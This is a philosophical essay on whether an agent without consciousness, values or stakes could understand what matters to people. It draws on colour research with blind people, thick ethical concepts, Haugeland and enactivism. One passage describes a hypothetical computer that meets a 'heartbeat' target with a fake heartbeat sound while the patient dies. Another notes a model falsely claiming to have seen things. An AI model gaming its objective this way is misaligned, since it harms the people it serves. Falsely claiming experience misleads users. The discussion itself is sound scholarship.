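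Neither reply shows that someone with no experience at all could understand what things mean to others. Mel's case counts against Véliz's claim that a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough, but not against the claim that it is necessary. People who can't imagine an octopus's suffering still know from their own lives what suffering is, and suppose that the octopus has some version of it. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the argument partly speculative. But Semler thinks opponents must now explain what having felt pain adds to knowing that pain is bad.

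Having felt something oneself might add a sense of scale. Anyone who has been in pain has some idea of what "unbearable" means, while the robot might know only that the word comes after "severe". But the word can be given meaning in other ways. Suppose the assistant knows that Mara would pay £300, sleep on an airport floor or give up her summer holiday to avoid missing Saturday morning. With enough comparisons like these, it could rank that loss among the other things she cares about as accurately as she could, and it would recommend the same flight as a friend who had felt dread. Véliz could reply that this is just a longer list. But if the list leads to the right decision every time, whatever it leaves out is not needed for deciding well on Mara's behalf, and could matter only for appreciating what her loss feels like.

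Véliz doubts that any list could be that good. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another unforeseen case. Semler replies that this is a problem with following a rulebook, and that a machine without consciousness needn't follow one. It could learn from examples instead, as ToMnet did. But a system that learns from examples can also pick up a poor substitute for what matters, such as tears for suffering. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it has.

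### What blind people know about colour

Colour is a good test of how much people can learn about an experience they have never had. According to *Aligning sensations*, John Locke wrote in 1690 of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that nobody would understand scarlet any better from words alone.

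In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021) describes the three experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. When the researchers asked for the common colours of familiar objects, only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, while nearly all of the sighted ones did. But the two groups had similar ideas about how colour works. Both thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, and that two books were less likely to be.

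Both groups also applied these ideas to imaginary objects. The researchers asked them to imagine a remote island where people used green gems for power and sprayed chemicals around their homes from yellow devices, and to guess whether the next object of the same kind would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again expected the colour to match for natural objects and for manufactured ones whose colour served a purpose. They also gave similar explanations. Some said that photosynthesis makes plants green, and about half of each group said that the colours of things like stop signs were a matter of convention.

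The blind participants did worse on the colour of bananas, which small children know, but much better on the principles. Someone who had only memorised what other people said would not have known what to expect of an imaginary gem. This makes it more believable that an observer could learn when and why people will be afraid without ever having been afraid. But such an observer might miss what people don't say. Perhaps sighted people rarely mention that bananas are yellow because they can all see it. People may also leave out what seems too obvious to say about fear, such as why a phone call from the airport is no substitute for being at the hospital.

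Blind people's knowledge of how things look has other limits. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agreed in one study that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged that bears are larger than cows. In another study, most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. The second limit would be more serious in an assistant. It might say, if asked directly, that people want to be with their parents before an operation, but then book the cheapest flight without using that knowledge.

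The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that a blind person cannot fully understand what colours mean to people. In his example, as Semler describes it, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. Rodogno says she could not grasp why certain colours go with certain moods, because the connection depends on how the colours look. He thinks that people similarly need moral emotions to grasp wrongness. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and could guess that red suggests anger because of its association with fire and blood. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* offers some indirect support for this reply. Colour-blind men matched 12 colours with 20 emotions in much the same way as other men, even when they were given only the names of the colours. But these men can see, and no doubt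 have favourite colours, so their situation is very different from that of the woman in Rodogno's example.

Pain also differs from colour in that its importance depends mostly on how it feels, which supports Véliz's view. Pain that didn't feel bad would hardly be worth avoiding, except as a sign of injury. A stop sign, by contrast, would work just as well if red looked to everyone the way green does now, so blind people can understand what the sign is for without knowing what red looks like. An observer who knew everything about pain except how it feels would be missing what makes it bad. But they could still know that it was bad, how bad it was and what would stop it, and the colour experiments suggest that people can learn facts of this kind from others.

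Blind people have to understand other people's experience of seeing. A blind friend of Mara's might need to work out that Mara's father will know she has been crying as soon as he sees her. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, found that adults blind from birth reason about what other people know from seeing in much the same way as sighted adults, and use the same network of brain regions to think about other minds. Bedny and colleagues concluded that this network develops from innate factors and from experiences that the brain represents abstractly, without tying them to any one sense.

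Learning this way may take longer. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave false-belief tasks to children aged seven to ten. The 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 with normal sight, and the size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* reports that other studies have found no delay in children whose blindness comes only from their eyes. Researchers also did not yet know whether blind adults get enough information from an ordinary conversation to infer what others are thinking as well as sighted people do. If blind people learn about other minds mainly through language, an observer who has to learn about a feeling from other people will depend heavily on how much those people say.

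### Imagining and asking

If people understood others by drawing on what they had felt themselves, then imagining themselves in someone else's place should make them more accurate. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this in a large set of experiments published in 2018. According to *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases*, people who tried to take another person's perspective put in more effort and felt confident that they had succeeded, but were no better at saying what was in the other person's mind. *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* summarizes the experiments similarly but adds that taking someone's perspective does help people overcome egocentric biases.

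Eyal and colleagues instead recommend "getting perspective", or finding out what the other person thinks, most simply by asking. The assistant can ask Mara whether she has noticed the tight connection as easily as a friend can. But the experiments don't show that experience is useless, because everyone who took part had felt pleasure and pain, and may have needed that experience to understand what other people told them.

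Having been through the same thing might help more than imagining it. *A Mother Makes a Better Nurse* reports interviews with nurses who cared for newborns and had recently returned to work after having a child. One said that when she drew blood from a crying baby, her heart ached as if someone were stabbing her, and that she now stayed longer to comfort the babies. Another said she could really empathise with a mother in tears because she had cried when her own child was in hospital.

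These nurses clearly felt more than before, and at least one of them behaved differently. It is harder to tell whether they also understood more, because they were describing their own empathy. A nurse who once cried from fear may assume that a mother is frightened too, when the mother is exhausted or relieved. The travel agent who sat through her own mother's operation could make the same mistake with Mara. She would probably be kinder to Mara than the clerk at the next desk, but she might be no better at guessing which flight Mara wanted.

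### Understanding the answer

Asking helps only if one can understand the answer. When Mara says that she is dreading Saturday, her friend knows what she means because she has dreaded things herself. A listener who had never felt anything might be like someone trying to learn Hungarian from a dictionary that defines each Hungarian word with others they don't know. On this view, testimony works only between creatures that already have some experiences in common. Kim's experiments can't settle the matter, because the blind participants could draw on hearing, touch and feeling to make sense of what people told them about colour.

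A language model trained only on text has much less to go on. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and an early text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various objects have. The 60 objects came in pairs of the same shape, one with a reason to be colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and one without, such as an instruction manual.

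The researchers compared each person's estimates with the average for a separate group of sighted people. The correlation was 0.72 for sighted participants and 0.59 for blind ones. GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5. Like the people, it gave more colours to the objects that had a reason to be colourful. But the size of the difference between its estimates within each pair agreed with the blind participants' estimates (0.60) and not reliably with the sighted participants' (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues conclude that language contains information about how colourful things are, and that people and models don't learn it in the same way.

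So a system can learn something about the visible world from words alone, without sharing any senses with the people who wrote them. Its explanations are less trustworthy. When asked about the instruction manual, GPT-4 began its answer with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen anything and had presumably picked up the phrase from people who had. An assistant could likewise have learned from people to tell Mara that it knows how she feels. Saying so would not be evidence that it had ever felt anything or that it understood her.

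Dread is also harder to learn about than the number of colours on a book. Even so, much of what people say about dread connects it to events and choices, not just to other feelings. Dread comes before an event and usually goes away if the event is cancelled. It keeps people awake, makes them check the time of the last train, and leads them to buy things they otherwise wouldn't. A listener who knows all this is better off than the person with the Hungarian dictionary, because the listener can connect the words to recognisable things in Mara's life. Testimony needs some common ground, but much of that ground can be a shared world of hospitals, flights and fathers. The listener still couldn't learn from this what dread feels like.

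Many theologians have held that God knows everything and cannot suffer. These claims can't both be true if knowing what suffering is like requires having suffered. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a God who knows everything must be "omnisubjective", which means perfectly grasping every conscious being's experience from that being's own perspective. She compares this to complete empathy. Someone who empathises with a frightened friend has a kind of copy of the friend's fear, but knows that it is a copy and isn't afraid of anything themselves.

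Critics can ask whether a perfect copy of agony would hurt. If it would, God suffers after all, and if it wouldn't, the copy seems to leave out what God was supposed to know. But a believer who gave up omnisubjectivity need not conclude that God underestimates anyone's pain. God could still know exactly how bad each pain was for the person who had it, and what they would give to end it. An assistant would have to find these things out, and Mara may not have told it.

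## Whether one must value something to see why it matters to anyone

Suppose Mara asks her brother to lend her £80, and he agrees but makes her ask again in front of his friends. An observer might know exactly how bad this felt for her and still see nothing wrong with what he did. Some philosophers think an observer who valued nothing could not even tell which events people find humiliating. This argument would apply even to a creature that had every human sensation, including pain, but to which nothing seemed better or worse than anything else.

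### Describing and judging at once

"Humiliating" describes what happened to Mara and also condemns it. Philosophers call terms like this thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel", "tactful", "selfish" and "courageous" as examples. It contrasts them with thin terms such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", which have little descriptive content. Almost anything can be bad, but an act is selfish only if the person doing it gives some priority to their own interests. People often explain what they have at stake in thick terms, as when they say that a colleague betrayed them or that a delay was cruel.

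The term "thick concepts" comes from Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), which describes them as concepts that guide action but whose application also depends on the facts. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* illustrates this with infidelity. Calling someone unfaithful usually gives others a reason to treat them differently, but the accusation is false if the person broke no agreement.

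*Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) describes R. M. Hare's view that the meaning of a thick term has two parts. On this view, "kind" has a descriptive part that picks out a type of conduct and an evaluative part that expresses approval. If Hare was right, an observer who approved of nothing could learn the descriptive part and ignore the rest. Mara's assistant could then know that her brother had humiliated her in much the same way that it knows her flight has a connection.

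### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell thinks this division is often impossible. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and counts what a kind person notices as knowledge. In a paper two years later, McDowell argued that someone who ignored the point of a concept like kindness could not acquire this knowledge. Applied to humiliation, the argument goes like this:

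1. If "humiliating" meant a neutral description plus disapproval, an outsider could learn the description alone and use it to predict which new events people would call humiliating.
2. An outsider who made no attempt to understand why people mind being humiliated could not predict this.
3. So "humiliating" does not divide into a neutral description and disapproval.

People usually accept step 2 because the cases have nothing neutral in common. Mara has to ask twice for money. A professor gets a round of applause for managing to switch on the projector. A hospital porter leaves a patient in a busy corridor in an open gown, and a boxer realises that his opponent has stopped trying. These events involve different movements and words. Adding more neutral detail doesn't help much, since a life model also sits undressed in front of strangers and may not mind. The cases resemble each other only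 to someone who sees each as lowering a person in a way that people mind. Philosophers call a concept with cases like these shapeless at the neutral level.

McDowell does not claim that the outsider has to share the community's values. In the passage that Blomberg quotes, he says there "need be no difficulty" in predicting how people will use a word without sharing their admiration for what it describes. He thinks the difficulty arises for someone who doesn't even try to make sense of that admiration.

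Hare missed this distinction when he replied. He imagined being a "hard-bitten" person who recognises the qualities that others call kind but does not esteem them. Such a person could still predict that people would call someone with slightly different qualities kind, because the new qualities would be very like the old ones. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the qualities are neutral, which McDowell denies. If kind acts resemble one another only in being kind, the hard-bitten person must already understand kindness to see the resemblance.

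Neither side has proved its case. Blomberg calls the dispute a stand-off between intuitions but thinks the burden of proof is on Hare, because Hare has to show that every thick concept has a neutral equivalent, while McDowell needs only one that doesn't. The encyclopedia also mentions that such equivalents may exist undiscovered, just as people used the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew it was H₂O.

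Simon Blackburn thinks that "funny" and "gross" are shapeless but that "cruel" and "courageous" are not, partly because concepts with a neutral shape are easier to teach, so most of our concepts should have one. If he is right, McDowell's argument would fail for some of the words that matter most in describing people's stakes. But it is hard to state what all the ways of being cruel have in common without using the idea of cruelty, and nobody has produced a definition that works.

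Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a compromise. They analyse a courageous act as, roughly, one that is good because someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. This divides the concept into parts, as Hare wanted, but one of the parts is itself evaluative. To decide whether a man who ran into a burning house was courageous, you have to know whether what he went in for was worth the risk, as his daughter would be but his hat would not. An outsider who wanted to predict what a community would call courageous would therefore have to know which goods its members rank above which harms, though it doesn't follow that the outsider must rank anything themselves.

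This argument concerns the least demanding kind of understanding, predicting and acting well. It is unusually ambitious, because most defenders of the stakes requirement are willing to concede that prediction doesn't require stakes and claim only that appreciating how much something matters does. But to establish the stakes requirement, the argument also needs the premise that nobody can make sense of what others value without valuing something themselves.

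### An observer who doesn't share the values

Williams agrees with McDowell that we shouldn't expect every thick concept to have a neutral equivalent. But he thinks an insightful observer, such as an anthropologist, can learn to anticipate how a community uses its concept, and even join in discussions about whether it applies, without holding the values behind it. He requires only that the observer grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination, and not treat it as an odd way of sorting neutral facts.

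Williams compares this to school slang. Suppose that only pupils at a certain school may call one of its buildings "Weeds". An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but if a pupil says it, the outsider can report that what the pupil said is true. Similarly, an anthropologist who would never use a local term of praise for a boy can still say that the locals' term applies to him. But while the outsider has another name for the building, the anthropologist has no word of their own that picks out exactly the same boys.

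People often understand what others value without valuing it themselves. An atheist from a devout family, for example, can usually tell which jokes her parents will find blasphemous. But the atheist values plenty of other things. She might be furious if someone joked about her dead grandmother, and she may use that reaction to imagine how her parents feel about jokes about God.

Whether Williams's observer has to value something depends on what it takes to grasp an evaluative point in imagination. Blomberg complains that neither McDowell nor Williams explains how grasping the point differs from accepting the value. One explanation is that the observer pretends to hold the value and notices what then seems outrageous or admirable. An observer who had never found anything outrageous would have little experience to draw on. Another explanation is that the observer knows what people use the concept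 for. The atheist knows that her parents believe God deserves reverence, that they think mockery denies him that reverence, and that they would rather leave a party than laugh. She could have learned all this as facts about them.

Some social scientists would say that facts are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes an example from Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word, but her mother thinks she lacks the experience to understand it. If that makes her use of the word unreliable, as the encyclopedia suggests, she would sometimes misapply it, perhaps by calling a two-week crush love or failing to recognise love in a couple who bicker. But a well-read 13-year-old might avoid these mistakes, and her mother would probably still say that she didn't know what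 love was. They would then disagree about something more than whether she could apply the word.

The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that people can never set aside their own concerns and adopt someone else's, so they understand others by merging the two outlooks. For example, studying another culture's prayers can change someone's idea of what prayer is. An observer with no concerns would have nothing to merge, but Gadamer's reason for thinking that merging is necessary wouldn't apply to it, because it would have no outlook of its own to set aside.

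### Seeing an end as worth pursuing

An observer could always predict which jokes would offend the atheist's parents and still wonder why anyone would care so much. The philosopher Stephen Grimm thinks answering this question takes a kind of understanding that we never need to understand volcanoes or cells.

On Grimm's account, we understand a natural thing when we grasp how its parts depend on one another, so that we can tell what would happen if some of them changed. Much of our understanding of people is similar. *Why Study History?* (Grimm 2016) gives the example of Alexander the Great, who invaded India in 326 BC because he wanted to reach the ends of the world and the Great Outer Sea and believed the invasion would get him there. His decision depended on that desire and belief, much as a cook's watering eyes depend on the onions. A historian who identifies the desire and belief understands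 the invasion in the same general way as a scientist understands the tears.

In another paper from the same year, Grimm argues that someone could know all this and see how Alexander's desires fitted together, yet still be missing something if they didn't see what was so good about reaching the Outer Sea. Morales-Carbonell (2021), in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, explains that Grimm calls the missing element "understanding-as-taking-to-be-good", which requires being able to recognise the other person's goal as desirable or worth choosing. Understanding why onions make a cook cry doesn't require seeing anything good about it.

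This claim is about the second grade of understanding, explaining why something matters. If someone asks why Mara wants to see her father before the operation, we can say that her company will comfort him, but the explanation must eventually end with something the listener recognises as worth wanting. If nothing seems worth wanting to the listener, the explanation can never end that way.

The listener could instead stop at the fact that people generally want company when they are frightened, just as physicists stop at some law they can't explain further. An observer who treated human wants this way could trace every connection between Mara's fears, hopes and plans, and answer most questions about her correctly. Grimm would say that such an observer understood Mara only as we understand a volcano. That objection has some force, but it is hard to say what else the observer would get wrong.

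Morales-Carbonell argues that much of what Grimm describes is ordinary knowledge of how things depend on one another. On his reading, to recognise something as desirable in Grimm's sense is to recognise that one could desire it oneself, and we learn what we can desire in the same ways we learn what other people can. For example, we can learn that Sven can want chocolate from the fact that he has eaten it before, from the fact that his sister Sara likes it and they have similar tastes, or by imagining him wanting some. Morales-Carbonell allows that one way of understanding people does go beyond this, which is to make oneself actually desire what the other person desires.

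This objection makes Grimm's kind of understanding less mysterious, but a creature that wants nothing still could not have it. Such a creature could use all three methods on itself and would correctly conclude that it could not desire chocolate, the company of a father, or anything else. If understanding Mara's goal requires recognising that one could share it, the creature cannot understand her goal, however good its methods are.

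Understanding probably doesn't require that much. You may be unable to imagine wanting an airline sick bag, but you can probably understand why some people collect them if you have ever enjoyed completing a set of something. Grimm's view is more plausible if the observer only has to value something that the other person's goal serves or resembles. Nearly every human meets that condition for nearly every human goal. This weaker version of the view is a form of the any-stake requirement, with valuing as the stake.

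### Reasons and emotions from the inside

Mara knows thousands of things when she chooses a flight, including the price of each ticket, the date of the operation, the colour of the airline's planes and the capital of Peru. She can use logic to work out what follows from these facts, but not to decide which of them to think about. Karsten Stueber builds an argument on this limit in *Rediscovering Empathy*, according to Levin's review of the book. To understand Mara's thoughts as her reasons, an observer has to see why the operation bears on her choice and the colour of the planes doesn't. Stueber thinks an observer can do this only by imagining themselves in her position and using their own judgement of what is relevant, which he calls re-enactive empathy.

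His second argument is that a thought can be a reason for my action only if I recognise it as mine. To see how Mara's thought could be a reason for her, I must therefore entertain it as if it were my own. With both arguments, he tries to show that simulation is necessary for understanding reasons, whereas most simulation theorists claim only that people rely on it.

Levin finds neither argument convincing. If re-enactment leads to accurate predictions, what people with particular values find relevant must follow some pattern, and an observer could in principle learn approximate rules describing it. The observer would need to know Mara's values, but would not need to share them or pretend to. As for the second argument, people giving reasons for their actions don't usually mention their own thoughts. Mara would say "because Dad's having an operation", which is a fact about her father. Levin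 concludes that re-enactment is useful and may well be our normal method, but that Stueber has not shown it to be essential. Hutto, in *Understanding reasons without reenactment*, adds that knowing a person's story is often enough to understand their reasons, and that Stueber has yet to give a convincing case where it isn't.

Stueber's arguments apply to prediction as well as explanation, since an observer who can't tell what is relevant to Mara won't predict her choice or make sense of it. The arguments would support the stakes requirement only if nobody could judge relevance without valuing something. This is plausible for people, who mostly notice what bears on their own aims. But if Levin's rules exist, something that knew Mara's aims could use the rules to work out what was relevant to those aims.

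Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, describes humane understanding, which such rules would not provide. It means directly grasping that another person's emotion makes sense. It comes only from empathy, which for Bailey means taking up someone's perspective in imagination in an emotionally charged way. Suppose a friend hears that Mara had to ask for the money twice. The friend could infer that Mara's anger is reasonable, because her brother had already agreed and had no need to make her repeat herself. But she would have humane understanding of the anger only if she imagined standing in that room and found the whole scene infuriating.

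This belongs to the third grade, appreciating how much something matters to someone. Bailey's account of where humane understanding comes from directly implies that an agent that can't have emotionally charged thoughts can't have it. But the account doesn't show that the agent would be wrong about whether Mara's anger was justified or how serious the insult was. It does explain why Mara might feel that someone who agreed with every word she said had still not understood her.

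### The amoralist

One of the brother's friends watches and says afterwards that it was cruel. He is right and could explain why. But he wasn't moved to stop it, and he would do the same to his own sister if it amused him. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist, and use him to test whether people can make moral judgements that have no influence on them.

Hare thought that such people could be using a word like "good" in an "inverted commas" sense, to allude to other people's judgements without making one. For example, a man with no interest in art might call a painting "good" and mean only that critics praise that kind of painting. On this view, when the friend says "cruel", he means what other people call cruel. The philosopher Michael Smith later compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who can name colours reliably with the help of a machine. People disagree about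 whether that person has mastered colour words, so reliable use alone can't settle whether the amoralist really makes moral judgements.

Whichever way that dispute goes, the friend understands a great deal. He can predict what will humiliate Mara, and if he disliked her he could use this knowledge to hurt her. He sees why she would want to avoid humiliation, because he would hate to look small in front of his own friends. He can re-enact her reasons, and he could vividly imagine her shame. So he seems able to meet every condition that McDowell, Williams, Grimm and Stueber set, and possibly Bailey's too, without any concern for Mara.

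But the friend still cares about his reputation, his comfort and his own amusement, and Hare's hard-bitten man presumably still wants to eat. Amoralists show that one can understand what matters to people without being moved to protect it, but they leave open whether someone to whom nothing mattered could also understand it.

The inverted-commas use of a word also depends on people who use the word to make their own judgements. If "cruel" only ever meant "what other people call cruel", there would be no judgements to refer to, as in a town where every restaurant critic just reported the other critics' opinions. The amoralist does not depend entirely on other people, since he knows from his own case what it is to mind being shamed. An agent that valued nothing would rely on other people for both the meaning of the word and the point of using it.

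### Learning the words from people who mean them

A language model learns from a large amount of text in which people call things cruel, humiliating or kind, give their reasons, and argue about doubtful cases. How well existing models apply these words is an empirical question. But suppose that one of them applies "humiliating" to new cases as reliably as people do, and that it values nothing.

One could take this to refute McDowell's second premise, since the model would predict how people use the word without caring about anything or needing a neutral definition. Blomberg reports Jonathan Dancy's 1998 argument that connectionist models, which are networks that learn from examples, show that mastering a shapeless concept by natural means is at least possible. Such a network can respond to a new case because the case resembles many old ones in ways that no short formula captures. If so, Hare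 was right that a hard-bitten observer can follow how everyone else uses the word, even if he was wrong about how the observer does it.

One could also say that the model got the pattern from people who do care. McDowell's outsider doesn't try to understand why anyone minds being humiliated, whereas the model's training text is full of explanations. Someone who describes an audience laughing at them often adds that they wanted to disappear and never went back. To predict such text well, a model has to learn much about which losses of standing people mind, and in front of whom. The resemblances it relies on may therefore be evaluative. That would make it more like Williams's anthropologist than McDowell's outsider, and its success would not be evidence against McDowell.

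An experiment could help decide between these readings. Researchers could train one network on neutrally worded accounts of events, each labeled by whether people found the event humiliating, and another on the same accounts plus people's reasons for minding. It would count against McDowell's premise, at least for the word "humiliating", if the first network did as well on new cases as the second, and would give the premise some support if only the second did well. The hard part would be writing the neutral accounts, because even "laughed at him" suggests why he minded.

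The second reading protects McDowell's premise but not the stakes requirement. McDowell says that an observer must make sense of what people value, and the requirement adds that only something with values of its own could do so. If a model that valued nothing had learned to make sense of what people value from their explanations, the addition would be false, at least for predicting what people will find humiliating. A defender of the requirement could reply that the model hasn't made sense of anything and only repeats what people have worked out. The defender would then have to say what making sense of a value involves beyond applying the word for it correctly and explaining why it applies.

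The model would still depend on those people. Suppose hospitals began posting videos of patients waking up from anaesthetic, and nobody had yet decided whether this was humiliating. The model could predict that people would come to object, but it would be right only if they did. People who cared could also argue that everyone else was wrong to find the videos harmless. A model could write the same argument, but on Véliz's view it would not be defending anything it valued.

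Mara's assistant needs to realise that borrowing the £80 from her brother would hurt her in ways beyond owing the money, but it doesn't need to settle what counts as humiliating. An assistant that had learned this from other people's stories about their families could look for a cheap direct flight from another airport before suggesting that she ask her brother.

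## Whether having something to lose makes the difference

A chess program is no worse off after losing a game. It has no reputation to protect, and deleting it mid-game would not deprive it of anything it wanted. Some philosophers think this is why machines don't understand people. They argue that things matter only to a being that could fail or die, and that only a being to which things matter can understand what matters to others. If they are right, more reading would not help Mara's assistant, because nothing could ever go badly for it.

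The argument seems to require only the risk of failing, though, not the risk of dying. An immortal woman with a mortal father would have as much reason to hurry to Leeds as Mara has.

### Following a story

The philosopher John Haugeland put the argument in its best-known form in a 1979 essay on how machines might understand ordinary language, where he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, sets out four things that Haugeland thought a reader must bring to a text. The first is a grasp of the rules, since a chess move makes sense only in relation to the moves before it. The second is common sense. If someone leaves a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet", a reader has to know about raincoats to see that "it" means the raincoat. The third is a sense of the whole situation, as in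 a detective story, where the plot determines which stray remark was a clue. The fourth is that readers must care about who they are and how their own lives are going.

*The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, retells the stories Haugeland used to defend the last of these. In one, a woman's pet rat is following her around a campus when a dog frightens it and it runs up inside her trouser leg. She can't move without crushing it, so she "very sheepishly" lowers her jeans and pulls it out, and the passers-by applaud. To translate "sheepishly" into German, someone has to choose between words meaning simple, stupid and bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was. He also thought only a being with a sense of itself that events can awkwardly compromise could understand embarrassment.

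In another story, from Aesop, a farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake takes revenge by biting his animals. The farmer then brings the snake a present and suggests that they are even and should be friends. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son and it can never forget its tail. A reader who thought losses could be offset might find the farmer's offer sensible. An airline would make the same mistake if it thought refunding Mara's ticket made up for the morning she missed.

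These stories are good evidence that understanding people takes more than grammar and a dictionary, but weaker evidence that the reader must have something to lose. To see why the snake refuses, a reader has to know that a dead son can't be replaced and that fathers don't get over it. Haugeland also has to claim that nobody could know this in the right way without a life that could go wrong.

### Machines that pass the tests

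Lemelin accepts that language models now seem to meet Haugeland's first three conditions. ChatGPT correctly says that it is the raincoat that is wet, and researchers who once used ambiguous pronouns to test machines for common sense have conceded that language models beat the test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) and argues that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense".

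In 1979, Haugeland's argument was partly a prediction that a machine without a sense of self would choose the wrong German word. If such a machine chooses the right one, then either Haugeland was wrong, the machine cares after all, or understanding the story takes more than translating it well. Lemelin takes the last option, drawing on Martin Heidegger, who also influenced Haugeland. Heidegger used "care" for the way people exist in time. They find themselves in lives they didn't choose, are absorbed in what is in front of them, and are always heading towards something they might become. Mara, for example, is already her father's daughter, is busy typing in a card number, and is trying to be someone who was there when it mattered.

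Lemelin thinks this kind of care transforms all of a being's other abilities, rather than being one more component that an engineer could add to a language model. On this view, a system without it isn't even reading, however well it answers questions about the text. The problem with this view is that no answer from the system could count against it. If Mara's assistant warned her about the connection, explained why the morning mattered and dropped the subject when her father asked her to stay away, Lemelin could still say that it had not read her message.

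A more testable version of the idea concerns how people respond to being wrong. In Lemelin's example, a biologist who studies cell division must revise her views to fit the details, and getting them right matters to her sense of who she is. Haugeland made a similar point in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, where he called responsibility the defining feature of human intelligence. A responsible thinker abandons a theory when observations contradict it. If this depends on caring, a system that doesn't care should be prone to leave its mistakes uncorrected as long as they have no bad consequences for it.

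In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) imagines a mistake of this kind. Someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat, so it installs a machine that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the sound no longer meant anything and rush to the bedside. Spivak adds that language models in 2026 do poor work unless someone keeps checking them. But the imaginary computer fails because its instruction is narrow, and careless people also meet targets while missing their point. Spivak expects someone to eventually build a machine that cares, and thinks the difficulty will be making it want the patient to be well, so that the easiest way for it to stop being bothered is to help the patient.

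Jacob Browning applies a related argument to language models in *Personhood and AI* (2024), saying in the subtitle that they "don't understand us". Lemelin counts him among those who think the models can't understand because they lack sociality. Having a place in social life brings its own risks. If Mara's friend forgot about the operation, she might lose Mara's trust and would probably dread the next phone call. The assistant could apologise in the same words, but it would have no friendship to repair.

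These stakes are social, so a machine could have a body that breaks and still lack them. They also seem more relevant to Mara's situation than a need for electricity would be. But one can understand people without having any standing with them. A historian who reads a dead woman's letters has no standing with her to lose, and may understand her better than her neighbours did. Browning's defenders can reply that the historian learned what trust is from other people. Even if humans do learn about one another's stakes through social life, it remains open whether a system could learn the same things from a record of it.

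### What food is to a bacterium

Enactivists give the argument a biological basis. They hold that having a mind begins with what a living thing does to keep itself alive. The philosopher Evan Thompson uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only in relation to something that needs to eat, so the bacterium's need gives the sugar a meaning that its chemistry alone does not.

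Ezequiel Di Paolo added that staying alive allows only two conditions, alive and dead. For things to go better or worse for an organism, it must also register that it is heading for trouble and do something about it. A candle flame keeps itself going for a while but does nothing to avoid running out of wax. On this view, a machine that just stops when its battery runs out has no more at stake than the flame.

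Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo extended the account to understanding other people. They argue that much of this understanding happens in the interaction rather than inside either person's head. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they may keep stepping the same way, although both are trying to get past. The pattern comes from their interaction, and they have to resolve it together. Similarly, Mara's friend might joke about hospital food, hear silence and change her tone, and only then realise how frightened Mara is.

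An assistant also takes turns in a conversation and can adjust when a remark is poorly received, so requiring participation doesn't exclude it. Enactivists would say that it isn't a real participant because nothing in the exchange means anything to it, which makes the social half of their account depend on the biological half.

The biological half doesn't obviously exclude software either. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that embodiment means continually negotiating what the body does, how it is made and whether it holds together, not just having a body or moving it around. They conclude that a program that can't move through physical space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

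### Needing food and understanding hunger

If the enactivists are right that nothing can have meaning for a being without needs, that explains how sugar can matter to a bacterium. It doesn't yet explain why an observer must have needs to understand that sugar matters to the bacterium. Sugar is food because the bacterium needs it, and a biochemist discovers that need by studying the bacterium.

The argument needs an extra premise to get from one claim to the other, namely that an agent can understand what matters to another only if something matters to the agent itself. Something matters to the biochemist, as it does to every human, so examples of people who understand what matters to others can't refute this premise. They can't support it either, because humans also share many other traits, and the examples don't show that this is the one such understanding requires.

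One reason to accept the premise is that people may get the idea of something mattering from their own lives. But having a stake clearly isn't enough to learn it. The bacterium can die, yet it understands nobody, and SM, the woman without an amygdala, lived with ordinary dangers all her life without learning what frightens other people. If people do learn from their own case, they probably learn from feeling and wanting things, which the earlier arguments covered. Being at risk adds little unless the agent somehow registers the risk, as Di Paolo's addition to the theory implies.

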